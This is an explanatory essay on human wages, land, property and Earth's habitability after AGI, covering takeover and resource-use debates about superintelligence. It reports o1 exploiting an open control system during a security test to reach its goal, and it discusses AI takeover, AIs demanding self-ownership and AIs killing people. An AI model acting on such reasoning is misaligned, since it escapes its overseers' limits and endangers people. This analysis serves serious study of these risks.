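Horses are the best-known example of workers that machines made too expensive to keep. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, according to a history quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The United States had nearly 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 44 per cent fewer by 1940, and under 3.4 million by 1958. Southeast AgNet (2026), citing the farm census, reports that American farms had more tractors than horses and mules by 1954.

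Comparative advantage still applied to horses as machines replaced them. According to the history, there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage eventually became too low to pay for their feed. The number of horses in England peaked long after the Industrial Revolution began. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still pulled ploughs and made short journeys. A century of rising demand for their work didn't protect them from the internal combustion engine, so two centuries of rising human wages are limited evidence about how AI will affect pay.

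Horses and people also competed for land. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that the American cropland used to feed horses and mules peaked at 93 million acres in 1915. That was about 1.4 hectares per animal, more than seven times the cropland the world now uses per person. A farmer who bought a tractor could sell the crops his horses would have eaten. Smith thinks feed mattered less than the space for stables in cities and the time people spent caring for the animals, but that space and time also had better uses.

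Those who think people could still earn wages point to several differences between people and horses. One is that engines could replace horses at nearly everything they did, whereas AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, which leaves people room to specialise. Critics answer that engines were also better than horses at some things and worse at others. A horse can steer itself, heal and reproduce, but people still bought engines because they were cheaper for most jobs and factories could make as many as anyone wanted. The supply of AI can also grow much faster than the supply of workers, since starting another copy takes minutes and raising and training a person takes about twenty years.

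People, unlike horses, can also use new technology such as tractors, which helps explain why farmers could still make a living after food became cheap. This ability would help them less if AI could drive tractors better than people, because Trammell's investors would then have little reason to buy a tractor for a person to use.

The most important difference is that people own the machines, whereas horses owned nothing. People may spend what the machines earn on human singers, carers and craftsmen. Chess fans still watch human players, although no human can beat a computer. But Byrnes points out that this spending only moves money between people. If people earned money only from each other and kept buying goods from AI, their money would eventually run out.

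### Income without wages

Barnett is optimistic about human welfare despite his forecast for wages, and expects most people to have other sources of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people could live on investments, rent and government payments. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They run Mechanize, a company that wants full automation to come as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making it sound attractive.

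They base their optimism on the growth of social spending, which rose from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in developed countries today. They argue that the rich would have stopped this growth if they could. Trammell adds that redistribution might become easier, because governments now avoid taxing productive people too heavily for fear of discouraging them, and taxes would not discourage robots.

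However, welfare states developed in economies that needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. A government that got its revenue from a few AI companies would depend much less on the public, though voters might still be able to remove it. The argument also assumes that people will continue to own the AI. One of Smith's worries is that AI will successfully demand to own itself, in which case its profits would no longer go to people.

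Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation might starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Their own example suggests that others would be less safe. They compare humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar, who live in comfort on the work of migrants and receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Migrants make up 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce but are excluded from most of its welfare benefits. People in a poor country with no AI companies to tax could be similarly excluded and, unlike the migrants, might not have jobs.

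## Whether people could live apart in an economy without AI

People who could not earn enough from an AI economy might still work for one another. Farmers could feed mechanics, who could repair the farmers' tractors, and together they could live much as people did before AGI. Restrepo used this idea to prove that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer, even if nobody is generous to them.

### Restrepo's proof

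The proof, which Restrepo calls Proposition 6, compares an economy before AGI, in which people do all the work, with a later one in which AGI can do any of it. Let W₀ be the total of all wages before AGI and W₁ the total afterwards. The first economy uses no compute, so its wages add up to everything it produces. The proof then runs:

1. Take a small share n of the workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, and move them into a no-AGI zone.
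2. There they produce n × W₀. This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that one per cent of the inputs yields one per cent of the output.
3. The rest of the economy loses n × W₁, because in a competitive market a worker's wage equals what she adds to output.
4. Competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so the move can't raise the total. The gain, n × W₀, is therefore no larger than the loss, n × W₁.
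5. It follows that W₁ ≥ W₀.

Suppose a million workers together earned $50 billion a year before AGI and their wages then fell to $40 billion. Moving 10,000 of them into a zone without AI would cost the AI economy $400 million a year, but they would produce $500 million a year in the zone. Anyone could profit by setting one up, and employers would have to raise wages to keep their staff. This would work even if no zone were ever set up, just as a worker who can always go back to the family farm won't accept a job that pays less.

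The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it starts from an economy with no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that the real transition starts from an economy that is already partly automated. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job, and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured".

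They also question constant returns to scale. One per cent of the world's workforce is 36 million people, enough to run most industries. But a village of a thousand would have about one resident with type 1 diabetes, and it could not make her insulin with an industry one eight-millionth the size of the world's.

### When the zone needs land

The proof's most important assumption, which Restrepo states, is that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He says that the logic "breaks down" if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Step 2 is the one that fails, because farmers who move into the zone can't produce as much as before without as much land, and the AI economy may be willing to pay more for that land. Thompson and colleagues add that the result would hold again only if AI replaced materials, space and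 energy as well as labour.

Restrepo replies in a footnote that wages and the returns to land, added together, would still rise even if AGI did nothing to expand the supply of land. The same proof works if the workers take their share of the land with them. The zone then produces what it did before AGI, while the rest of the economy loses their wages and the rent on their land, so this combined income can't be lower than before. People own both the land and their labour, so AGI can't make them worse off as a group.

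Matthew Barnett's formula for output shows how this could affect people who own no land. In the extreme case, where AI workers and equipment grow 9,000-fold and need all the sunlight reaching the Earth, the wage falls by 60 per cent while the rent on each hectare rises about 3,600-fold. The table gives incomes as a percentage of national income before AGI.

| Who receives the income | Before | After 9,000-fold growth |
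|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 60 | 24 |
| Landowners | 10 | 36,000 |

The footnote is correct that the sum would rise more than 500-fold, but a worker with no land would still lose more than half her income. Food would also be far more expensive. Wheat land in Kansas typically rents for $150 a hectare per year, so the 0.19 hectares of cropland that each person relies on would rent for about $30 a year now. After the change, it would rent for over $100,000 a year. Only people who owned roughly enough land to feed themselves, or could eat food that needed much less land, would be safe.

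Land is very unevenly held. The largest 1 per cent of farms cover about 70 per cent of the world's farmland, and most people live in towns and cities. Restrepo's footnote says that "we" own the land, but this is true only in the sense that its owners are human.

### Wheat and solar panels on the same hectare

A much smaller change than this could take land away from farming. The figures below are round numbers close to American ones in the mid-2020s.

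| | Wheat | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of one hectare | 3.5 tonnes | 1,000 megawatt-hours |
| Price | $200 a tonne | $50 a megawatt-hour |
| Gross value | $700 | $50,000 |
| Energy in the output | 14 megawatt-hours | 1,000 megawatt-hours |
| Rent to the landowner | $150 | $2,500 |

Wheat and electricity sell for about the same price per unit of energy. The solar panels earn 70 times as much as wheat on the same area of land because they capture 70 times as much energy, even though gaps between their rows leave much of the ground uncovered.

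The solar company spends most of the $50,000 paying back the cost of the panels, frames and wiring, which is roughly $700,000 per hectare. But the $2,500 it can offer for the land is still far more than a wheat farmer can pay.

To match the solar company's rent, a tenant who grows wheat on this field would need $3,050 from a crop that sells for $700, assuming her other costs stayed the same. She could stay only if the price of wheat rose more than fourfold. Otherwise her landlord would let the lease run out, and she would lose her living even though the soil, the sunlight and her tractor were as good as ever.

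A farmer who owns the field can accept the offer. His $2,500 in rent buys 12.5 tonnes of wheat, over three times what he used to harvest, and he no longer has to work for it. He is better off as long as somebody still grows wheat. If most landowners accepted such offers, wheat would become scarce and his rent would buy less of it.

The field could supply each of 16 people with 2,100 kilocalories a day. Grain for one person now costs about $44 a year, and it would cost about $190 if the farmer had to match the solar company's rent. If machines made solar panels almost free and the AI economy could use all the electricity it could get, the rent could approach the full $50,000. Grain for one person would then cost about $3,200 a year, or nearly $9 a day. Almost half the world's people live on less than that. This is an upper estimate, because more panels would make electricity cheaper unless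 demand kept up.

The example is much less worrying today because there is cheaper land elsewhere. Solar panels don't need the rain and decent soil that wheat does, so they can go in deserts. All the panels in the world, including those on roofs, would fit on well under 1 per cent of the world's cropland. There are about 2.8 billion hectares of barren land, compared with 1.6 billion of cropland. Solar farms on all the barren land would supply about 320 TW, 17 times the energy people use now. Solar companies do rent farmland, mainly because it is flat, already cleared and often close to power lines, but a farmer who loses a field to them can usually find another.

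Barren land would therefore delay competition for fields until energy use had doubled about four times from today's total. Four doublings would take about 19 years at the pace the IEA projects for data centres, and about four years in Binder's automated economy.

### What ownership rests on

A farmer's best protection is her right to refuse every offer for the field she owns, but that right depends on other people. An official records her title, a court upholds it, and the police remove anyone who ignores the court. Lawmakers must also refrain from taxing her so heavily that she loses the field, or taking it for public use.

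Economists have long explained why societies have clear property titles. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a paper about who should own AI systems that act for themselves, notes that where ownership is unclear, land may lie fallow, nobody maintains it, and nobody can borrow against it. Indigenous communities can also lose land if they have never documented their ownership. These are good reasons for an AI economy to have clear titles too, but they don't require the owners to be human.

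In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose the protection of the law without any AI rebelling or making a sudden leap in ability. In their view, governments look after citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits how badly even a dictator can treat them and their families. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose little by neglecting its people.

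The state could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem elsewhere, because citizens would depend on the state for income and have no economic leverage over it. They also expect firms and countries that keep people in charge to be outcompeted by those that don't, and the winners to use their wealth to influence the law.

They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop making goods that only people need. The loss of those goods would affect even a community that had kept its land. A farmer in a no-AGI zone who bought her fuel pumps from outside could find that the factory had closed because too few human customers remained.

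These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to question, because a slow loss of income gives voters time to notice and object, and for some years they would still have the power to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each country would hesitate to act alone for fear of falling behind. This is plausible for an arms race, but less so for a law that protects farmland, for example.

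### Evidence from oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse, and offer some evidence by comparing AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need educated, productive citizens to tax, and many such governments have done little for their people. Economists call this the resource curse.

The evidence is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, attribute the difference to rulers sharing the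 money when they fear the public might otherwise overthrow them.

Drago and Laine doubt that this fear of revolt would survive advanced AI, because a government with machine surveillance and cheap armed drones could spot an uprising early and crush it. They compare this to the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could afford bronze weapons, which let them dominate everyone else. They cite research that power and wealth became more evenly spread once cheap iron let armies of ordinary people carry arms. Autonomous weapons might reverse this if only a few people controlled them.

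Drago and Laine's hopeful case is Norway, which has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and they cite a study finding that well-established democracies generally escaped the political damage oil did elsewhere. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, Norway's citizens have more reason for confidence than Equatorial Guinea's. Unlike oil, AI could also replace civil servants and soldiers.

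Drago and Laine suggest judging whether a country is heading in this direction by where its government gets its revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. A rich country that came to rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil would depend much less on its workers.

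The same shift would give a conqueror more to gain. Today most of a country's wealth comes from the work of its people, who are hard to control and produce less under occupation, so a stronger neighbour usually does better by trading with them. Once land and minerals are worth more than human work, an invader could take nearly everything of value and run it with its own machines.

### Taxing people off their land

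A government could force farmers off their land by taxing it, without seizing it. In one online debate about property after AGI, a participant asks how people could pay taxes on land that AI could put to better use. He says his flat could hold several hundred racks of servers. If AIs outnumbered people and could vote, they might set taxes on land, or even on matter, so high that only AIs could pay them.

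Fairly low taxes on land would be enough to take the entire value of a farmer's crop. If a field produces about $700 of wheat a year but could earn $2,500 in rent from solar panels, a tax of 28 per cent on that potential rent would equal the value of the wheat. If the field could earn $50,000, a tax of 1.4 per cent would take the same amount. Many American counties already charge about 1 per cent of a property's market value each year. Land that rents for $50,000 would sell for around $1 million to a buyer who wanted a 5 per cent return, so the yearly tax would be $10,000, or 14 times the value of the wheat.

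American farmers mostly avoid this problem because every state has some scheme for taxing farmland on what it earns as a farm rather than on what a developer would pay for it. A similar rule could protect a no-AGI zone for as long as lawmakers kept it, but it would cost the AI economy more in forgone tax each year.

Others reply that people wouldn't need to earn anything from their land. Someone who owned shares in the AI economy could pay rising taxes out of rising dividends, much as retired people do now. This would work for people with savings, provided their shares grow at least as fast as their tax bills.

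A second reply is that AIs would respect human property out of self-interest. Power shifts unpredictably, so an AI that helps rob the weak may later become weak itself. Secure property also encourages investment and trade, which would benefit AIs as well as people. But an attack on human property would not necessarily put AIs' own property at risk. A group can agree to rob outsiders and still respect ownership among its members, as governments have often done.

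### People who lost their land

Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed over 5,200 acts to enclose common land and open fields in England. The acts covered 2.8 million hectares, about a fifth of the country. Before enclosure, villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood on land they didn't own, some by legal right and others by custom. An act abolished these uses and divided the land into private plots. Large landowners could start the process even if many of their poorer neighbours objected.

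People with a legal claim usually received a plot as compensation, though many small owners had to sell because they couldn't afford to fence it. People who had used the commons only by custom often got nothing. Economic historians have found that enclosed parishes later had higher yields but more unequal landholdings. As in Restrepo's footnote, enclosure benefited landowners as a whole but hurt people who had only their labour and the use of someone else's land.

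Native Americans lost most of their land despite having legal claims to it. By the 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 the federal army began to drive out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. The Cherokee could support themselves, but they still lost their land because their neighbours wanted it and the government sided with those neighbours.

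Native Americans later lost land through the property system. In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided land that tribes had held in common into family plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. The government held each family's plot in trust, free of tax, for what was supposed to be 25 years. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for owners they judged competent. The owners then had to pay property tax, and many sold their plots or lost them for unpaid taxes. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American land shrank from 56 million hectares to 19 million. This is a close precedent for the worry that taxes could force people off their land after AGI.

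These precedents are an imperfect guide because settlers wanted the same fertile farmland as the people they displaced. An AI economy could use deserts, the sea floor or space, so it might have less reason to take fields.

### People who kept a separate economy

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known example of people who limit their use of technology and have kept their land. They number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. Most travel by horse and buggy, and their homes aren't connected to the electricity grid. The surrounding society could easily overpower them but has accommodated them. In 1965 Congress let self-employed Amish people opt out of Social Security, the national pension scheme, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

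However, the Amish economy is only partly separate. Amish families buy steel, diesel fuel and medicine from outside, go to ordinary hospitals, and pay income and property taxes. In the largest settlements most men no longer farm for a living, mainly because land has become too expensive. They build houses and furniture instead, and sell many of them to other Americans. If those customers lost their wages, or if machines made equally good furniture for a tenth of the price, the Amish would have trouble paying their taxes and buying land for their children.

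The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, come much closer to complete separation. They probably number between 50 and 200, and they live by hunting, fishing and gathering. Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, and the islanders have attacked many of those who tried. But their island covers only 60 square kilometres, nobody else has much use for it, and India could end their isolation at any time.

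Both groups are tiny. The Amish make up about 0.1 per cent of the American population, so the country gives up very little by accommodating them. A zone for everyone whose work had lost its value might have to hold billions of people.

### What the zone would have to keep in and out

The zone would also need tools, and the owners of those tools might prefer to invest elsewhere. In Trammell's example, wages fall because investors put their money into machines that work without people. A participant in the forum exchange *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* noticed that the workers would do far better if they cut themselves off from the rest of the economy. Savings that couldn't leave the zone would have to go into tractors and workshops for its members, so wages there would hold up.

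The wall around the zone would have to keep savings in. If an investment returned 5 per cent a year inside the zone and 50 per cent outside, anyone with savings would want to send them out, and the zone's workers would gain from stopping them. This conflict does not arise in Restrepo's model because the model includes no tools that people own and could move.

Cheap imports would be just as tempting. If the AI economy sold tractors for a tenth of what the zone's own factory charged, a farmer would gain by buying one. Once enough farmers did so, the factory would close and the zone would depend on the outside for tractors and parts. The zone could ban such imports, but its members would then be poorer than they needed to be. The Amish maintain similar limits through a shared religion and by shunning members who break their vows, but a zone of unemployed people from different occupations would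 have neither.

### Whether people would keep the skills

A zone that people set up after years of relying on AI would also need members who could still do the work. Early evidence suggests that some skills fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the drop.

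Other studies suggest that people who learn a skill with AI may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, ran a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than those who practised without it. The harm largely disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers.

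These studies measured narrow tasks, over a few months at most, and none of them involved growing food or repairing machines. They suggest that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI. But people can also lose skills through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and students stop paying for training as soon as they expect machines to take over the work. This can happen before the machines do the work well. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a government that no longer needs an educated workforce has less reason to pay for human teachers, even if parents still want them.

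Farming skills would probably last longest. Hundreds of millions of people still run small farms, many with few machines. In rich countries only a few per cent of workers farm, and most of them would not know how to farm without diesel, bought seed and a dealer to fix the tractor. Amish farmers still train draft horses and make harnesses, so they could teach others, though not many at a time.

People can choose to preserve a skill they no longer need. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The training took only a few hours of lessons and a sextant, whereas keeping an entire economy in reserve would mean running old steelworks, refineries and drug factories at a loss and persuading young people to spend their careers working in them.

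Equipment sets a similar time limit. The machines that make tractor parts eventually wear out, and someone has to know how to build new ones. A working career lasts about forty years, so if people stopped running a type of factory when AGI arrived, almost everyone who had run one would have retired forty years later. Manuals would survive, but they would probably help little with the most complex products. Timothy Lee guesses that restarting chip production from equipment and textbooks could take decades. A zone without chips, using the technology of about 1950, would be much easier to supply, although hardly anyone still makes machinery of that kind. People who wanted such a zone would do best to build it while experienced workers were still around to run it, but most of those workers would then still have jobs outside.

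## Whether the cost of sparing Earth is low enough to protect it

Enthusiasts for rapid AI development often say that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth, because the solar system holds so much energy and material that it could get all it wanted elsewhere. If that were true, people would not need to protect their farms from it.

For energy, Earth's share is easy to calculate. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance d from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr², so its share is

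πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun, could let Earth have its sunlight and still collect 99.99999995 per cent of the Sun's output.

Sparing Earth would actually take somewhat more sunlight than the ideal figure. The Sun is over a hundred times as wide as Earth, so a simple hole in the shell would have to let out light from the whole face of the Sun, and most of that light would miss the planet. If the shell stood halfway between the Sun and Earth, the hole would lose about 5 parts in a million of the Sun's light, some 12,000 times the ideal figure. Mirrors could recover most of this loss.

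Earth's share of the useful matter is much larger. Earth has half the mass of the four rocky planets and about 2,500 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt. The Sun is 333,000 times heavier than Earth, but it consists almost entirely of hydrogen and helium. An AI that wanted iron and silicon might consider Earth a rich deposit. It could build collectors without Earth, because Mercury could supply nearly 8 kilograms for every square metre of a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

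### The billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the enthusiasts in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77 but has no reason to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random in $77 gifts, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77.

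Readers pointed out that Arnault gives large sums to charity. Yudkowsky replied that his comparison was narrower, and that Arnault will spend $77 on something if he wants it, but his wealth explains very little about whether he will. Similarly, the size of the solar system would not help people if a superintelligence didn't want them to live. If it did, it could keep them alive in a much smaller solar system, since their bodies use only 800 gigawatts.

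A better objection is that people would be asking to keep something already theirs, rather than asking for a gift. One reader imagined Arnault seizing a company you founded, which earned $77 a year, and building it into one earning $170 billion. Most owners in his position would probably let you keep the $77. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered that many others could make the same appeal, including every other species and every earlier AI, and that humanity seems special mainly to humans. Others replied that people would at least be special as the makers of AI. But the difference between taking something and declining to give it would matter to an AI only if it already had some respect for what belongs to others. The objection therefore depends on the AI's values, as Yudkowsky said any such argument must.

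Taking Earth's sunlight would also require effort and resources. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI would kill people only if the gain outweighed what it took to do so. The United States, for example, could easily conquer Costa Rica but has too little to gain. Others replied that a superintelligence with microscopic machines or engineered diseases could kill everyone with almost no effort, though nobody has shown this to be possible. The gain would be considerable in any case, because the sunlight reaching Earth, though a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, is 9,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses. An AI deciding whether to take it would weigh that energy against the effort of getting it. Energy it had elsewhere would affect the decision only if it already had enough.

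### Whether an AI would ever have enough

Yudkowsky treats this as a separate premise, and it needs a separate defence. His simplest argument is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault. It searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer.

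The episode is good evidence that o1 persists at a task but weak evidence that it would seek resources without limit, because it had no use for anything more once it had the answer. Some game-playing programs also stop pursuing further gains once a win is secure. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, often takes more moves than it needs when it is sure to win. Its developers tried penalising long games, but this either had no effect or made it play worse. The Go commentator Michael Redmond noticed that AlphaGo would let a two-point lead shrink to half a point near the end of a game, because its training rewarded only winning.

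An AI with a goal that it could complete might use very little energy. Yudkowsky replies that an AI content with a modest result might still build a more ambitious AI to secure it, since this could take the least effort. He also argues that if training produced an AI with a hundred goals, a single goal without an upper limit would be enough to make more energy always worth having. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

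The premise is easier to accept for a population of AIs than for one. If a thousand AIs had modest wants and one wanted everything, the one would expand unless the others stopped it. *On Eating the Sun* argues that competing AIs would have to turn the Sun into machinery to keep up with each other. It predicts that a coordinated group would do so too, since the group could later convert the machines into something else, though it might think longer first.

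Developers might be able to train AI to want less. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends making AI systems very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that make contracts between people and AI credible. A risk-averse AI should prefer a reliable income to a gamble on taking over the world. This would protect people while a takeover was risky, but would protect them less once an AI could be almost certain of success.

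### Soares's reasons for expecting the worst

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that people would tend to die "as a side effect" of an indifferent AI using the world's resources. He gives three reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023).

One reason an AI might not spare Earth is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, which is roughly right for land. Burning all the world's plants, which contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, would release some 1.8 × 10²² joules. This equals 30 years of humanity's present energy use, but only a little over a day of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 50 millionths of a second of the Sun's output. An AI might find that energy useful in its first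 years. The energy would add almost nothing to what a Dyson sphere collects, though Soares is right that an AI could collect both.

The loss of sunlight is a more serious danger. Soares says Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart, but enclosing the Sun might leave Earth warm. A shell inside Earth's orbit would have to shed its heat, and if it did so evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before. That energy would arrive as infrared, which crops can't use, so people would still starve.

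Soares's remaining reason, which doesn't depend on resources, is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them all forever.

The researcher Carl Shulman disagrees in the same discussion. He says that guarding every person with several superintelligent AIs would take little energy. Five guards as efficient as human brains would use 100 watts, the same as the body of the person they watched. An AI could also leave people their farms and destroy the chip factories, without which they could not build a rival AI for decades. Fear of a rival is therefore a stronger motive for an AI that has only just gained power and can't yet spare the guards or reach every factory.

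### Heat from industry on Earth

People could lose a livable planet long before anyone enclosed the Sun, because of the heat that industry gives off. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach it and absorbs the other 122,000. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1,220 terawatts. Humanity uses 19 terawatts, and

1,220 ÷ 19 ≈ 64 = 2⁶

so six doublings of present energy use would produce as much heat as a 1 per cent increase in the sunlight Earth absorbs.

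The planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

4πr²σT⁴ = P

Here P is the total of absorbed sunlight and waste heat, σ is a constant of nature, and T is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin (the ground is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat). For small changes, this gives

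ΔT ≈ ¼ × T × ΔP/P = ¼ × 255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.6 °C

This simple balance leaves out the effects of warming, such as melting ice and more water vapour in the air. An extra 1 per cent is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, six doublings of energy use would cause around 2 °C of warming, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

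| Doublings of present energy use | Waste heat | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from the simple balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,200 TW | 1% | 0.6 °C |
| 8 | 4,900 TW | 4% | 2.5 °C |
| 10 | 19,000 TW | 16% | 10 °C |
| 13 | 156,000 TW | 128% | 58 °C |

If energy use doubled every year, the pace of Binder's automated economy, it would reach the level in the table's first row in six years and the third row in ten. At that pace, the oceans would not delay the warming for long. If all the heat stayed in the top 70 metres of the sea, that layer would warm by 1 °C in about three years at 1,200 terawatts and in about two months at 19,000 terawatts.

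How much an AI economy would heat Earth depends heavily on its energy source. Nuclear reactors, fusion plants and fossil fuels add all their heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than the ground. But after about four doublings, an AI economy that relied on solar power would run out of barren land and start to compete with farms for space. One that relied on fusion would overheat the farms a few doublings later.

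Fossil fuels would do damage sooner than waste heat. Humanity's waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre, while the carbon dioxide people have added to the air traps more than 2 watts per square metre. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who answered Soares in the same thread, considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere.

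### Moving industry into space

Shulman expects waste heat to push industry off the planet. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview, he says the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does. Computer chips have little need to be on Earth, since they could work in orbit and send results down.

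The energy needed to leave Earth would not be much of an obstacle. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules. A good spacecraft solar panel produces 100 watts per kilogram, so it would generate the energy needed to lift it in about a week, or ten weeks if the rocket wasted 90% of its fuel's energy. But someone would first have to build the rockets and the factories that make them, which would add to industry on Earth for some years.

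Whether industry left Earth early enough would depend on who decided when to move it. People would want it to leave before the heat ruined their harvests. An indifferent AI would have reason to move it only when the heat hindered the AI's own operations, and chips can work at 80 °C, which no crop survives. The AI might also keep its mines and factories on Earth after expanding into space, since it could have both.

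A growing industry in space would eventually harm people too. If collectors spread evenly around the Sun caught 1 per cent of its output, they would dim the sunlight on Earth by 1 per cent. Energy use would have to double about 38 times from its present level to reach that point, compared with about six times for waste heat on Earth to have an effect of the same size. Moving industry into space could therefore give people about three more decades even if its energy use doubled every year, but it would not protect them forever from an AI that never stopped expanding.

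### How little concern it would take

All this assumes that the AI doesn't care about people. Christiano's main objection is that Soares never asks how much it would have to care. Christiano guesses that killing people could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. If sparing people means giving up so little, even a slight preference for or against them would matter more than the resources.

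The effect of a month's delay can be estimated from the size of the region that an AI could ever reach. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away are already out of reach, even at the speed of light. Each year of waiting shrinks this distance by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a month's delay would lose

3 × (1/12) ÷ (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹

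of the galaxies, or one in about 64 billion. This falls within Christiano's range.

A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people often pay much more than that for things that matter little to them. Christiano notes that humanity would willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most people doubt exist. He expects AI systems to have a similar mixture of preferences, and he can't see how anyone could be confident that they would have no concern for the civilisation that made them.

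In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter would take even less, and copying their minds into computers might take as little as a trillionth. An AI with only a little concern for people might therefore shelter them or copy their minds, and let its industry boil the oceans. The people in the shelter would survive, but they would depend on the AI to provide for them.

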